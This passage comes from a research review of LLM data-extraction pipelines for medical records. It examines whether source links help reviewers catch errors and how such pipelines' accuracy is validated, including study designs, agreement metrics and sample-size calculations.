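Participants still rated their own performance slightly lower when they used Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding information yourself makes you more familiar with it, and so more confident. The lower confidence may be reasonable, because someone who goes from one highlighted passage to the next sees less of the record and is less likely to come across something that contradicts the answer.

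Scout's outputs probably contained few errors for users to find. A manual check of 187 claims from five outputs found only six without support, and two of those were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four involved outdated information or symptoms that Scout misread from a list. In each case the record contained related text, so a user who checked might have found something that seemed to fit. The trial also compared Scout with the record system alone, so it cannot separate the effect of the citations from the effects of the search and draft answer.

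Parikh, Kolla and Beothy led a randomized trial, *Human-AI teaming to improve accuracy and efficiency of eligibility criteria prescreening* (2026), in which staff reviewed charts to see whether cancer patients qualified for research studies. A model's help improved accuracy modestly, mostly for biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment, but reviews took about the same time in both groups, averaging 37.4 minutes in one and 37.8 in the other. Parikh and colleagues attribute weak results in some areas to automation bias.

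### Opening the link and reading enough

Source links can help clinicians catch errors only if clinicians open them. The best available figure on how much clinicians check comes from *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 126 health professionals at a hospital in Romania. The survey was about chatbots, most of which do not link to the patient's record. The 56 respondents who regularly used AI to write clinical documents reported checking an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line, and 36 of them had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. People who trusted the tools more tended to check less (rank correlation −0.31).

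People may overstate how carefully they check, so the true rate of checking could be lower than reported. Links might raise that rate by making each check quicker, or lower it if seeing a link reassures people enough that they don't click.

Clinicians like source links. The 46 who tried Parambath and colleagues' click-to-inspect interface gave it an average of 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. But the team had refined the summaries with clinicians beforehand and did not measure whether participants caught any errors. One participant said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary", but that trust is helpful only when the summary is correct.

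Participants valued being able to check only the important or unexpected statements. That makes sense for a doctor with a few minutes before an appointment, but it is a poor way to check research data. A reviewer who opens links only when something seems odd will not check the invented patient's date of 3 March, because it looks no more surprising than 14 March.

More precise links do not necessarily lead people to make more corrections. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks an LLM's answers about research papers into claims and matches each one with evidence. The 26 researchers in the study trusted the answers less with this interface than with ordinary citations, which suggests that they had noticed weaknesses. Yet they edited the text about as much in both conditions, which the paper attributes to time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface.

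*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), another study outside medicine, did include a condition with no links. Eight people judged LLM answers with passages from a system called BLIP, passages from ordinary retrieval, or no passages. When they had no passage, or a poor one, they often searched the document for keywords. The study measured how useful people found the passages, so it cannot show whether they judged the answers more accurately. One participant said, a little worryingly, that "evidence containing keywords that match the question and answer feels more trustworthy." By that standard, the CT report would feel more trustworthy because it contains both "liver" and "metastasis".

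### Recognizing an error

Even experts overlook errors in text they are reading. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted error detection in complex clinical documentation*, May, Nokodian and colleagues (2026) planted errors such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen or conflicting laboratory values in simulated cancer discharge summaries. According to Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026), oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%, GPT o4-mini-high 87.8%, and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run itself, 35.6%.

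This study isolates the third step because the specialists had the documents and were asked to find mistakes. It did not test source links. A link narrows the search to a sentence or two, so reviewers might do better than 47.8% on errors visible in that passage. Planted errors in synthetic text may be unusually easy for models to catch, and false alarms remained a concern.

Missing information is harder to notice. *For the record*, a review of tools that turn clinical conversations into notes, points out that a reviewer must recognize what is absent to find an omission. People who know the patient have an advantage, as a pilot at Stanford illustrates. For 10 weeks, a system called MedAgentBrief drafted summaries of hospital stays for 11 physicians. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* explains that it tags each new statement with its source note and later links the tag to the full note. The physicians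 used the drafts for 57% of 384 discharges, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. In feedback on 100 summaries, they reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2.

These physicians were responsible for the patients and could compare a draft with what they remembered. An abstractor who has not met the patient, and is perhaps reading years later, has only the record. The feedback also includes only errors the physicians noticed, so it does not show what share of all errors they caught.

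The pilot also gives reason not to rely on users' impressions. More than 65% of the physicians thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved over 15 minutes per summary. The measured difference was about three minutes and not statistically significant. Reviewers could be just as wrong about whether links help them catch errors.

Automation bias makes errors even harder to recognize, because the reviewer sees the machine's answer before judging the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had made up the suggestions. The first 10 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

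| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the mammogram itself, so they did not lack evidence. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Training may not be enough either. In a trial summarized in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked on six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians assigned to deliberately flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free advice.

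### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Unlike those two experiments, the one in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) showed participants sources for the advice. The team built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers questions with citations to the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. Then they saw CORA's response and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that response, and kept or changed their own answer.

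Participants could not skip the citations, and the software helped them find sentences relevant to the question by highlighting them. The study therefore mainly measures whether participants recognized and corrected errors.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's answers to 82.6% afterward. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. With CORA's help, they did no better than CORA alone.

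Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate good reliance from bad. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers only the decisions where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers only the decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and is the share in which the physician kept the right answer. Ideally, both would be 100%. A physician who always followed CORA would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. The results were:

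$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{110}{171}=64.3\%\qquad\text{RSR}=\frac{31}{48}=64.6\%$$

So the physicians did not follow CORA blindly. But their behavior was very different when they thought that at least one citation supported its answer:

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR: switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
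| RSR: kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When CORA was wrong, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where the citations seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 2 of the 25 where the citations seemed unhelpful.

These numbers do not prove that the citations caused the harm. The physicians rated each citation after seeing CORA's answer. A physician half persuaded by the answer may have read the cited passage generously, while one who was sure CORA was wrong would have been more likely to reject both the answer and the passage. That could produce a similar pattern even if the citations had no influence. The groups are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17.2% to 52.6%.

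The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show whether citations made physicians better or worse at resisting wrong answers overall, or how much of the rise in accuracy came from a second look at the question. Chanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which citations, even random ones, increased people's stated trust in an LLM's answers.

The risk in chart abstraction could be smaller or larger than in dermatology questions because the tasks differ. Applying a guideline to a patient takes medical reasoning, but a reviewer of extracted data can often compare the value directly with the text. If the pipeline returns 4 March and the linked pathology report says 14 March, the reviewer can see the error without interpreting anything. For errors like this, the risk is probably lower than the dermatology results suggest.

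The CT report is more like the dermatology questions. It concerns the right patient, organ and disease, but it doesn't establish the date under the study's definition. Chanda and colleagues think such passages may be more dangerous than no citation, because they make an answer look verifiable.

An abstractor also usually sees the pipeline's value before forming their own answer, so RSR has no exact counterpart here. The physicians who resisted CORA had already committed to an answer, which gave them more to compare with the machine's answer than a reviewer has when starting from a pre-filled field.

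Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. In chart abstraction, a source can support a wrong value, as the pathology report does for 14 March, so a reviewer who correctly judges that the source supports the value will still accept the error.

### The case for links and the case against

Links make it practical to check a model's work. Without them, a reviewer with 269 notes has to search for the evidence or accept the value unchecked. People who used linked tools in the xllm and Scout studies worked much faster than people without them, and their finished work was at least as accurate. A busy research team is also more likely to keep a review step that takes three minutes per patient than one that takes nine.

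The dermatology study also contains evidence for links. The physicians' judgments of the citations were informative, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw a supportive citation and on 65.8% of the others. When the evidence looked weak, physicians nearly always resisted a wrong answer. Even when a citation seemed supportive, they adopted 93 right answers from CORA and gave up a right answer for a wrong one only 15 times. That balance depends on how often the system is right, but a good extraction pipeline is right most of the time.

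The main objection is that none of these clinical studies compared the same model output with and without links, so the benefits could come from the model's answers, the search or the second look. If so, the links might only speed up the work, or might even reduce the benefit by making wrong values more convincing.

Links also direct attention to the highlighted text. A clinician who checks 20 highlighted sentences may feel finished with the chart, although nothing on the screen prompted a search for missed values or conflicting notes. This risk is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

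A person and a model working together may not do better than either does alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 health care studies in which human-AI teams outperformed both the human and the AI less often than expected. These teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. A research team could apply this to its most important variables by having reviewers read the record and enter a value before seeing the pipeline's. That gives up much of the time saved, so it would be hard to justify for all 20 variables.

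On present evidence, links speed up review, and they probably help reviewers catch values that visibly differ from the cited text. There is much less reason to expect them to help when a definition is misapplied, because the cited passage still looks relevant, and no reason to expect them to help when a value is missed. The fourth premise may therefore hold for only some of the errors in a dataset.

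### A trial that could settle the question

A trial could settle the question by planting known errors in a pipeline's output and comparing reviewers who have source links with reviewers who do not. Both groups would see the same values on the same screen and have access to the full record, including scanned documents. The only difference would be that clicking a value opens the cited passage for the group with links. A third group extracting the data by hand would show whether the model's output helps at all.

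Each reviewer should work in all three conditions, with different patients and in random order, so that a few very careful people don't distort the comparison. Each chart should also appear in every condition, since some charts are harder than others. Two experts would need to read every full record beforehand, because the pipeline will make errors beyond the planted ones.

The planted errors should include several kinds, because links are likely to affect them differently. The invented patient could supply one of each:

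| Planted error | What the link opens | Expected effect of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, copied wrongly from the pathology report | A report that says 14 March | Helps, if the reviewer opens it |
| 3 March, which does not meet the definition | The CT report with the suspicious lesion | Could help or harm |
| 14 March, although the January letter has an earlier biopsy | A pathology report that supports 14 March | May harm, by making a further search seem unnecessary |
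| A blank where the record has a date | Nothing | None, or harm if the other links make the chart seem finished |

Chanda and colleagues propose also varying the citations. Right and wrong answers would each appear with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches the topic, one that contradicts the answer, or no passage. In chart abstraction, this design would show whether a relevant-looking passage persuades reviewers by itself, which their study could not establish.

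The error rate also affects how carefully reviewers check. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Reviewers who met that many errors in a research dataset would soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they do at work. A rate near 5% would be more realistic. Reviewers should know that the pipeline makes mistakes, but not how many or where. They should also have a normal workload, because time pressure affected the users of *PaperTrail*.

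The main outcome would be the share of planted errors that reviewers replace with the right value. The trial should also count right values that reviewers change to wrong ones, and measure how long reviews take. Software can log whether the reviewer opened the link, how long the passage stayed on screen, whether they looked at other notes, and whether they flagged the value. If links fail to help, the log would show where reviews went wrong, which matters because reviewers who never open the links need a different remedy from those who open them and still accept a wrong date.

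Such a trial would be larger than the xllm study, but not impractical. Suppose reviewers correct half of the planted errors without links, close to the specialists' 47.8%, and 65% with them. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted errors needed in each condition is about:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.65\times0.35)}{(0.65-0.50)^2}\approx 167$$

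This formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors reviewed by the same person are not, so it would be safer to double the number of errors to about 330. At an error rate of 5%, this would require 6,600 values, or 330 charts with 20 variables each. At 10 minutes per chart, each condition would take 55 hours, or less than three hours for each of 20 reviewers. The xllm comparison covered 207 values reviewed with the pipeline, which would contain about 10 errors at the same error rate.

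An overall result could still mislead, because links might help clinicians catch miscopied dates but make them more likely to miss misapplied definitions, and the two effects could cancel out. Testing each kind of error separately would take about 330 errors of that kind in every condition. If the budget allows only two kinds, the trial should cover these two, because existing evidence suggests that links affect them in opposite ways.

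## How the accuracy of extraction pipelines is validated

Even if reviewers use source links well, a research team needs to know how often its pipeline is wrong and on which variables. The team can measure this with a validation study, in which people who know the variable definitions abstract a sample of records and the team compares the pipeline's values with theirs. The score depends on which records the team samples, how the abstractors reach their answers, and what counts as a match.

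### Choosing the records

A team should test a pipeline on records it did not use to write the prompts, because prompts fit the quirks of the records they were written from and would score too high on them. Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, tested 12 models on notes from a Stanford clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. They drew 110 patients at random and used 10 of them to write ten yes-or-no prompts. A physician revised the prompts until GPT-4o answered every question correctly for those 10 patients. GPT-4o's accuracy on the other 100 patients was 95.5%.

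In *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline*, Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) had too few labeled records to set some aside for testing, so they measured accuracy on the same records they used to choose a prompt. Rett syndrome is a rare developmental disorder, and trofinetide, its first approved drug, often causes diarrhea. Clinicians had labeled 183 periods of treatment or follow-up, from 56 patients, by whether the drug caused diarrhea. The best of the five prompts tried was 84.2% accurate, which the team acknowledges is an upper bound.

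A pipeline may also do better or worse on ordinary patients than on the sample used to validate it. Chen and colleagues included only patients with at least three clinic visits, which gave their diagnoses time to settle. Dickerson and colleagues drew their 100 breast cancer patients from people who had received a commercial tumor-gene test, a selection that favored complicated cases.

Reviewers who check a simple random sample spend much of their time on values that are nearly always right. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* (2025) describes checking health record data in waves instead. The first wave uses a cautious sample to find where the problems are, and the second concentrates on them. In that project, checking the records revealed that the extraction program was built on the wrong assumption that every patient encounter includes vital signs.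 A targeted sample has a higher error rate than the full dataset, so the team has to weight the results before reporting an overall rate.

### Making the reference standard

Three lung specialists made the reference standard for the Stanford lung study. Each answered the ten questions for every note without seeing the other specialists' answers or the models'. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.88. They then met to settle their disagreements, still without seeing the models' answers.

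Chen and colleagues point out that the most senior person's view may win in such a meeting. A fourth physician who had not taken part could have settled the disagreements more independently. The study also scored the specialists against answers they had helped to choose, so their average accuracy of 96.2% is inflated.

Other studies have used fewer safeguards. A single clinician made the reference standard for VERGE, and another made the one for xllm, Neuse and colleagues' pipeline. In the Rett study, two nurses and two neurologists labeled each period together, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed independently. They also had no written guideline, which probably mattered. The team attributed 14 of the pipeline's 29 apparent errors on diarrhea to differences over how serious the diarrhea had to be to count.

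Some variables can be checked against a better reference than a person's reading of the notes. For genetic tests, Dickerson and colleagues used the testing companies' files. Their best model matched those files for 100% of patients on inherited BRCA1/2 mutations, 91% on PIK3CA mutations and 90% on ESR1 mutations. Agreement was lower for variables that were often recorded only in scanned PDFs or screenshots, which the pipeline never received. Those failures would have gone undetected if the reference standard had been made from the pipeline's input.

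### Scores for a single variable

Klusty, Solie and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records*, tested a pipeline on 100 patients at the University of Kentucky. One variable was whether the patient had ever had a stroke:

| | Experts: stroke | Experts: no stroke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: stroke | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Pipeline: no stroke | 3 | 83 | 86 |
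| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The pipeline agreed with the experts on 86 of 100 patients, so its accuracy was 86%. Its precision (the share of positive answers that were right) was 3 of 14, or 21%, and its recall (the share of true cases found) was 3 of 6, or 50%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is low if either of them is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times0.214\times0.5}{0.214+0.5}=0.30$$

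Cohen's kappa is low too. The pipeline said "stroke" for 14% of patients and the experts for 6%, so they would have agreed on 81.7% of patients if their answers had been unrelated:

$$p_e=0.14\times0.06+0.86\times0.94=0.817\qquad\kappa=\frac{0.86-0.817}{1-0.817}\approx0.24$$

Overall accuracy is misleading for rare findings because most of the score comes from patients who don't have them. In one study, a pipeline's accuracy for stroke was 86%, but a program that answered "no stroke" for every patient would have scored 94%. The pipeline's accuracy for the date of diabetes diagnosis was 85%, but all 85 correct answers were blanks, and it returned no date whose year matched the experts'.

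F1 can also mislead when a rule that ignores the notes would score well. In the Rett study, 35 of the 47 periods with diarrhea were at the six-month visit. Palacios and colleagues calculated that a rule that always predicts diarrhea at the six-month visit and never at other times would be 82.5% accurate, close to the pipeline's 84.2%. From their counts, the rule's F1 is about 0.69, slightly above the pipeline's 0.67. A validation study should therefore report how a trivial rule would score on the same records.

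Dates and measurements also need a rule for how close an extracted value must be to count as correct. In their main analysis, Dickerson and colleagues accepted a date if it was within 90 days of the expert's. Their two best models scored 90% and 96% for the date of metastatic recurrence. With a 30-day limit, they scored 90% and 82%, so the ranking reversed. For the invented patient, 3 March and 14 March are 11 days apart and would count as the same date under either limit. A biopsy in January would also be within 90 days of both, so an analysis with the 90-day limit would not reveal either the misapplied definition or the missing letter.

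The scoring rule can also make a pipeline look worse than it is. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, compared values extracted from Hungarian pathology reports with a database that experts had filled in by hand. If the database listed "adenocarcinoma" and the model returned the more specific "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma", they counted the answer as an error. Tumor size matched exactly in only 78.1% of reports, partly because a report may give one diameter for the invasive part of a tumor and another for the whole lesion. A better model might not resolve that disagreement, because it comes from the variable's definition.

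### How many values to check

Suppose a team checks 300 randomly chosen values and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest error rate that the result does not rule out, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099$$

The true error rate could therefore still be about 1%, which would mean 400 wrong values in a dataset with 2,000 patients and 20 variables. Under the "rule of three", finding no errors in $n$ values means the true rate could still be up to about $3/n$.

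The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the sample represents the whole dataset. But pipeline errors tend to cluster, because one misapplied definition can make the same variable wrong for many patients. If the 300 values include 15 for each of 20 variables, finding no errors in one variable is still compatible with an error rate of up to 18% for that variable. Palacios and colleagues checked only six of the pipeline's answers for each of 17 other symptoms and features of Rett syndrome. For nine of the 17, reviewers agreed with all six answers, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for each.

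Measuring accuracy for rare findings takes far more records than for common ones. The 50% recall for stroke is based on six patients, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 88%. To include about 50 patients with strokes, Klusty and colleagues would have needed roughly 830 charts, which would have taken their experts more than 400 hours to read at about 30 minutes per chart. Searching for likely stroke patients would reduce the reading, but the search could miss the same patients the pipeline missed.

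Running a model repeatedly on the same notes does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few different answers to check. Chen and colleagues asked every model each question ten times per note and report an accuracy of 97.5% for the best one (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 97.7%). This interval seems to describe how much the score varied between runs. The study had only 1,000 different answers to check, which would give an interval of roughly 96.5% to 98.5% even if they were all independent.

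### Comparing a pipeline with people

Perfect agreement is too much to ask on variables where experts disagree with each other. Cancer treatment histories are a good example. The patients in Dickerson and colleagues' study had received a median of seven lines of therapy, each consisting of one or more drugs given together until the plan changed. A second oncologist abstracted every patient's treatment history independently, and the team compared each result with the first oncologist's using Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are two lists of drugs:

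$$J(A,B)=\frac{\text{number of drugs on both lists}}{\text{number of different drugs on either list}}$$

If one oncologist lists five drugs and the other lists four of those plus a different one, the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The averages across patients were:

| Compared with the first oncologist | Cancer drugs | Exact lines of therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Second oncologist | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Best model | 0.91 | 0.77 |
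| Second-best model | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Research coordinators | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The models clearly beat the research coordinators, who do much of this work in practice, but fell short of the second oncologist, especially on lines of therapy. Before the study, the team decided to call a result encouraging if the confidence intervals of at least two models overlapped with the second oncologist's. The intervals for drugs did overlap, but this test is lenient because studies with fewer patients have wider intervals, which are more likely to overlap.

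A similar problem affects the claim that seven of the 12 models in the Stanford lung study reached human-level accuracy. The study found no statistically significant difference between these models and the specialists. To show that a model is about as accurate as a person, a team should decide in advance how large a difference it would accept, and then show that the true difference is probably smaller.

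Dickerson and colleagues also compared their two best models with each other. The two models' outputs had a similarity of 0.96 for drugs, higher than either model's similarity to the oncologist. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, because every model received the same prompts and retrieved text. If the search missed a drug, it was missing from the text that every model received.

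### Six validations side by side

UODBLLM is the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) pipeline for prostate MRI reports. Its accuracy figures come from two earlier studies by the same group, both described in *Development and Validation of a Generative Artificial Intelligence-Based Pipeline*. HeLIX uses Gemini 3 Pro to extract data on liver disease. *General-purpose large language models can achieve physician-level accuracy* reports HeLIX's results on simulated discharge summaries.

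| Study | Records and variables | Reference standard | Result | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UODBLLM | 424 and 228 MRI reports in the earlier studies; 16 variables in the current system | Manual abstraction in the 228-report study | Median accuracy per variable of 98.1% in one study; over 95% in the other | One health system |
| CIDER | 2,073 pathology reports; 7 variables | Hand-curated research database | 78.1% (tumor size) to 99.5% (sex) | Several Hungarian cancer centers, one database |
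| Dickerson and colleagues | 100 full charts; 13 variables plus treatment history | Oncologists; company files for genetic tests | Two best models at least 90% on all 13 variables | One health system |
| HeLIX | 50 simulated discharge summaries; 45 variables | Consensus of manual reviewers | 99.24% overall | No real patients |
| Chen and colleagues | 100 clinic notes; 10 yes-or-no questions | Consensus of three specialists | 70.2% to 97.5%, depending on the model | One clinic |
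| Klusty and colleagues | 100 patients; 5 conditions and their dates | Expert annotators | 82% to 97% for the conditions; 65% to 96% for the dates | One university's records |

The scores can't be ranked because the tasks differ so much. HeLIX had the highest overall score, but it was tested on one simulated document per patient. Dickerson and colleagues' models processed thousands of pages per patient, many of them irrelevant or repeated.

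An overall score also doesn't show how accuracy differs between variables. HeLIX made no errors on 35 of its 45 variables, so its roughly 17 errors were all in the other ten. Those ten had an average error rate of about 3.4%, compared with 0.76% overall. The UCSF prompts had a median accuracy of 98.1%, which means that half the variables scored below that. Researchers therefore need the score for each variable they plan to use, such as tumor stage.

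None of the six studies tested its pipeline at a hospital or health system that had no part in building it. CIDER comes closest, since its reports came from several cancer centers and varied in layout and terminology. But they all came through one research database, and Posta and colleagues say that other institutions would need to test it. Dickerson and colleagues describe their second group of 97 patients as external, but they also list the use of a single health system as a limitation. A second hospital would be a harder test because its templates, abbreviations and gaps in the record would be unfamiliar.

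The Stanford lung study offers the clearest comparison between versions of a model. Accuracy was 95.5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 92.0% with its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Precision barely changed, but recall fell from 0.913 to 0.796, so the newer model missed more than twice as many positive findings. Chen and colleagues had refined the prompts with GPT-4o and turned off the newer Claude model's extended reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of which model was better in general. Although both models are now old, the result shows that a team can't assume the accuracy it measured with one version will hold for another.

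Sometimes a team can't keep using the model version it tested. The platform that Palacios and colleagues used withdrew the original build of Claude Opus 4.6 before they could rerun their analysis. At Stanford, the hospital's gateway accepted a general model name such as "gpt-4o" and did not report which version had produced the output. The practical solution is to keep a set of labeled records and rerun the test on them whenever the model, prompt or document filter changes. The team should not also use these records to improve the prompts.

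### When the reference standard is wrong

Some of a pipeline's apparent errors are mistakes in the reference standard. Klusty and colleagues report several cases, without giving the number, in which expert review confirmed that the model had correctly identified a condition the annotators missed. In Dickerson and colleagues' second group of patients, the expert found 11 cancer recurrences and each of the two best models found 13. One of the two discrepancies was the expert's error.

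It seems fair to give the model credit for such cases, but correcting only the disagreements makes the score too favorable. Suppose a team has 1,000 yes-or-no values. The model gets 50 wrong and the annotators also get 50 wrong, and 30 of these are the same values, because the same ambiguous notes misled both. The comparison then looks like this:

| | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Both right | 930 |
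| Only the annotators wrong | 20 |
| Only the model wrong | 20 |
| Both wrong, and therefore in agreement | 30 |

Suppose a model extracts 1,000 values and agrees with the annotators on 960, so its measured accuracy is 96%. Experts then review only the 40 disagreements and find that the model was right in 20 of them, which raises its measured accuracy to 98%. But if the model and the annotators are both wrong on 30 of the values they agree on, the model's true accuracy is 95%, and the correction has moved the estimate further from the truth. To avoid this, experts should also review a random sample of the agreements, without knowing which values are agreements and which are disagreements.

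Missing values in the reference standard can also leave part of a pipeline's output unchecked. The database behind the CIDER study had no T stage, which describes the size and spread of the main tumor, for 1,136 of 2,073 reports. Posta and colleagues left these reports out of the accuracy calculation for T stage. The model returned a T stage for 713 of them, which the researchers suggest could help fill gaps in the data, though they acknowledge that nobody checked these values. The 95.6% accuracy for T stage comes from fewer than half of the reports, and would be the same if the model had invented all 713 values. Abstracting even 100 of those 713 reports again would have shown how far to trust the model's values.

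### When reviewers see the model's answer first

A less laborious way to validate a pipeline is to have reviewers check its values. Fisher, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline*, used this method for a study of lymphedema, a chronic swelling that often affects an arm or leg. GPT-5 filtered the notes, summarized them, and extracted 22 variables from the summaries. Reviewers compared the output of each step with its input and marked an answer wrong if it contradicted the text or left out something relevant.

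Reviewers checked the final variables against the original notes for only 25 patients and found 12 errors in 550 values, and nobody abstracted the variables independently. The abstract, however, reports 98% accuracy against the original notes "across 2858 patients/32,288 notes".

A reviewer who starts from the model's answer may accept a plausible mistake, as the radiologists did with wrong mammogram ratings. This lowers the measured error rate. If the true error rate is 10% and reviewers notice half of the errors, the study will report 95% accuracy. That detection rate is realistic, since the oncology specialists found about half of the errors planted in discharge summaries.

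The pipeline's first filter kept only notes with the word "lymphedema", and the reviewers did not read the other notes in the final check. A note that described "arm swelling since lymph node surgery" could therefore be missing from both the extraction and the test. The pipeline then used GPT-5 to discard notes that mentioned lymphedema only in passing. Reviewers read 100 of those discarded notes and found useful information in three. At that rate, about 3,500 of the roughly 117,000 discarded notes would have been useful.

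Fisher and colleagues chose this method partly because independent abstraction was impractical and partly to see what kinds of mistakes the model made. Reading the errors helped them improve early prompts, which were only 78% accurate for compression wraps and 82% for pneumatic pumps. A study with the resources for some independent abstraction could use both methods. Reviewers would abstract a subset of charts before seeing the pipeline's answers and check the rest with the answers on screen. If the error rate is much higher in the independent subset, reviewers are probably missing errors in the rest.

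### The VALID framework

Even a careful comparison with human abstractors covers only the sampled patients and usually treats each variable separately. *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data* (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes VALID (Validation of Accuracy for LLM/ML-Extracted Information and Data), a broader, three-part set of tests for cancer data.

To measure **variable-level performance**, the team compares the model's values with those of expert abstractors, one variable at a time. In a test described by Medical Economics (2025), Flatiron Health, the company behind VALID, compared the model with both a primary abstractor and a second one who repeated the work. Comparing the two abstractors shows how much disagreement to expect between people. The comparison with the model would catch the invented patient's date of 3 March if the abstractors entered 14 March. If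 they also overlooked the January letter, 14 March would be counted as correct.

**Automated verification checks.** Software looks for values that are implausible or contradict each other, such as a death before a diagnosis. These checks need no reference standard, so they can cover every patient. For the invented patient, both March dates would pass unless they conflicted with other data. If the patient had started a drug for metastatic cancer in February, a check would flag the diagnosis date of 14 March as too late, and someone looking for the reason might find the missing letter and the earlier biopsy.

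**Replication and benchmarking.** The team runs the same analysis on the model's data and on data abstracted by people, or compares the results with an outside source. *Considerations for the Use of Machine Learning Extracted Real-World Data*, an earlier Flatiron framework, explains that this is necessary because sensitivity and precision do not show how errors in several variables combine, or whether errors are more common among patients with a particular outcome, which could bias the study's estimates.

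With VALID, a team can also calculate the scores separately for demographic groups, in case the model does worse for some of them. This requires a large test set. If a group makes up 10% of patients, a sample of 100 will include about ten people from that group, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. *Approach to machine learning for extraction of real-world data variables* describes how Flatiron makes its test sets large enough to measure performance in subgroups as well as overall.

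Flatiron has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the kind of data that VALID evaluates. In its announcement of VALID, a vice president says it gives "us—and our customers—a clear basis" for judging efficiency and accuracy. Flatiron has also applied VALID to its own products. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer ... Dataset*, by Ward, Qian and colleagues, uses it to test a dataset that an LLM extracted. All five researchers worked for Flatiron, whose summary of the study reports accuracy close to that of manual abstraction and highly consistent survival estimates.

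The three parts are sensible whoever proposed them, and a peer-reviewed journal published the framework in 2026. But a company selling a dataset can choose variables, abstractors and analyses to replicate that suit its data, even without meaning to. A research team buying the dataset should ask for the scores of the variables it plans to use and, if possible, have its own abstractors check a sample against the records.

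### Whether studies validate the links

All three parts of VALID concern the values. A dataset could pass them with source links that lead to the wrong passages, and studies of other health care systems seldom test such links either. Zhao, Miao and colleagues, in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies of health care systems in which an LLM answers from retrieved text. They searched for studies up to May 2026 and counted how many reported each kind of evaluation:

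| What the study evaluated or reported | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| The retrieval step on its own | 47 of 157 (29.9%) |
| Whether answers were grounded in, or faithful to, the evidence | 41 of 157 (26.1%) |
| Evidence at a fine-grained level | 22 of 157 (14.0%) |
| Agreement between human evaluators | 26 of the 94 with human evaluation (27.7%) |

More than half of these systems answered clinical questions, so the percentages may differ for chart abstraction. The pattern is still striking because traceable answers are one of the main reasons to use retrieval in health care.

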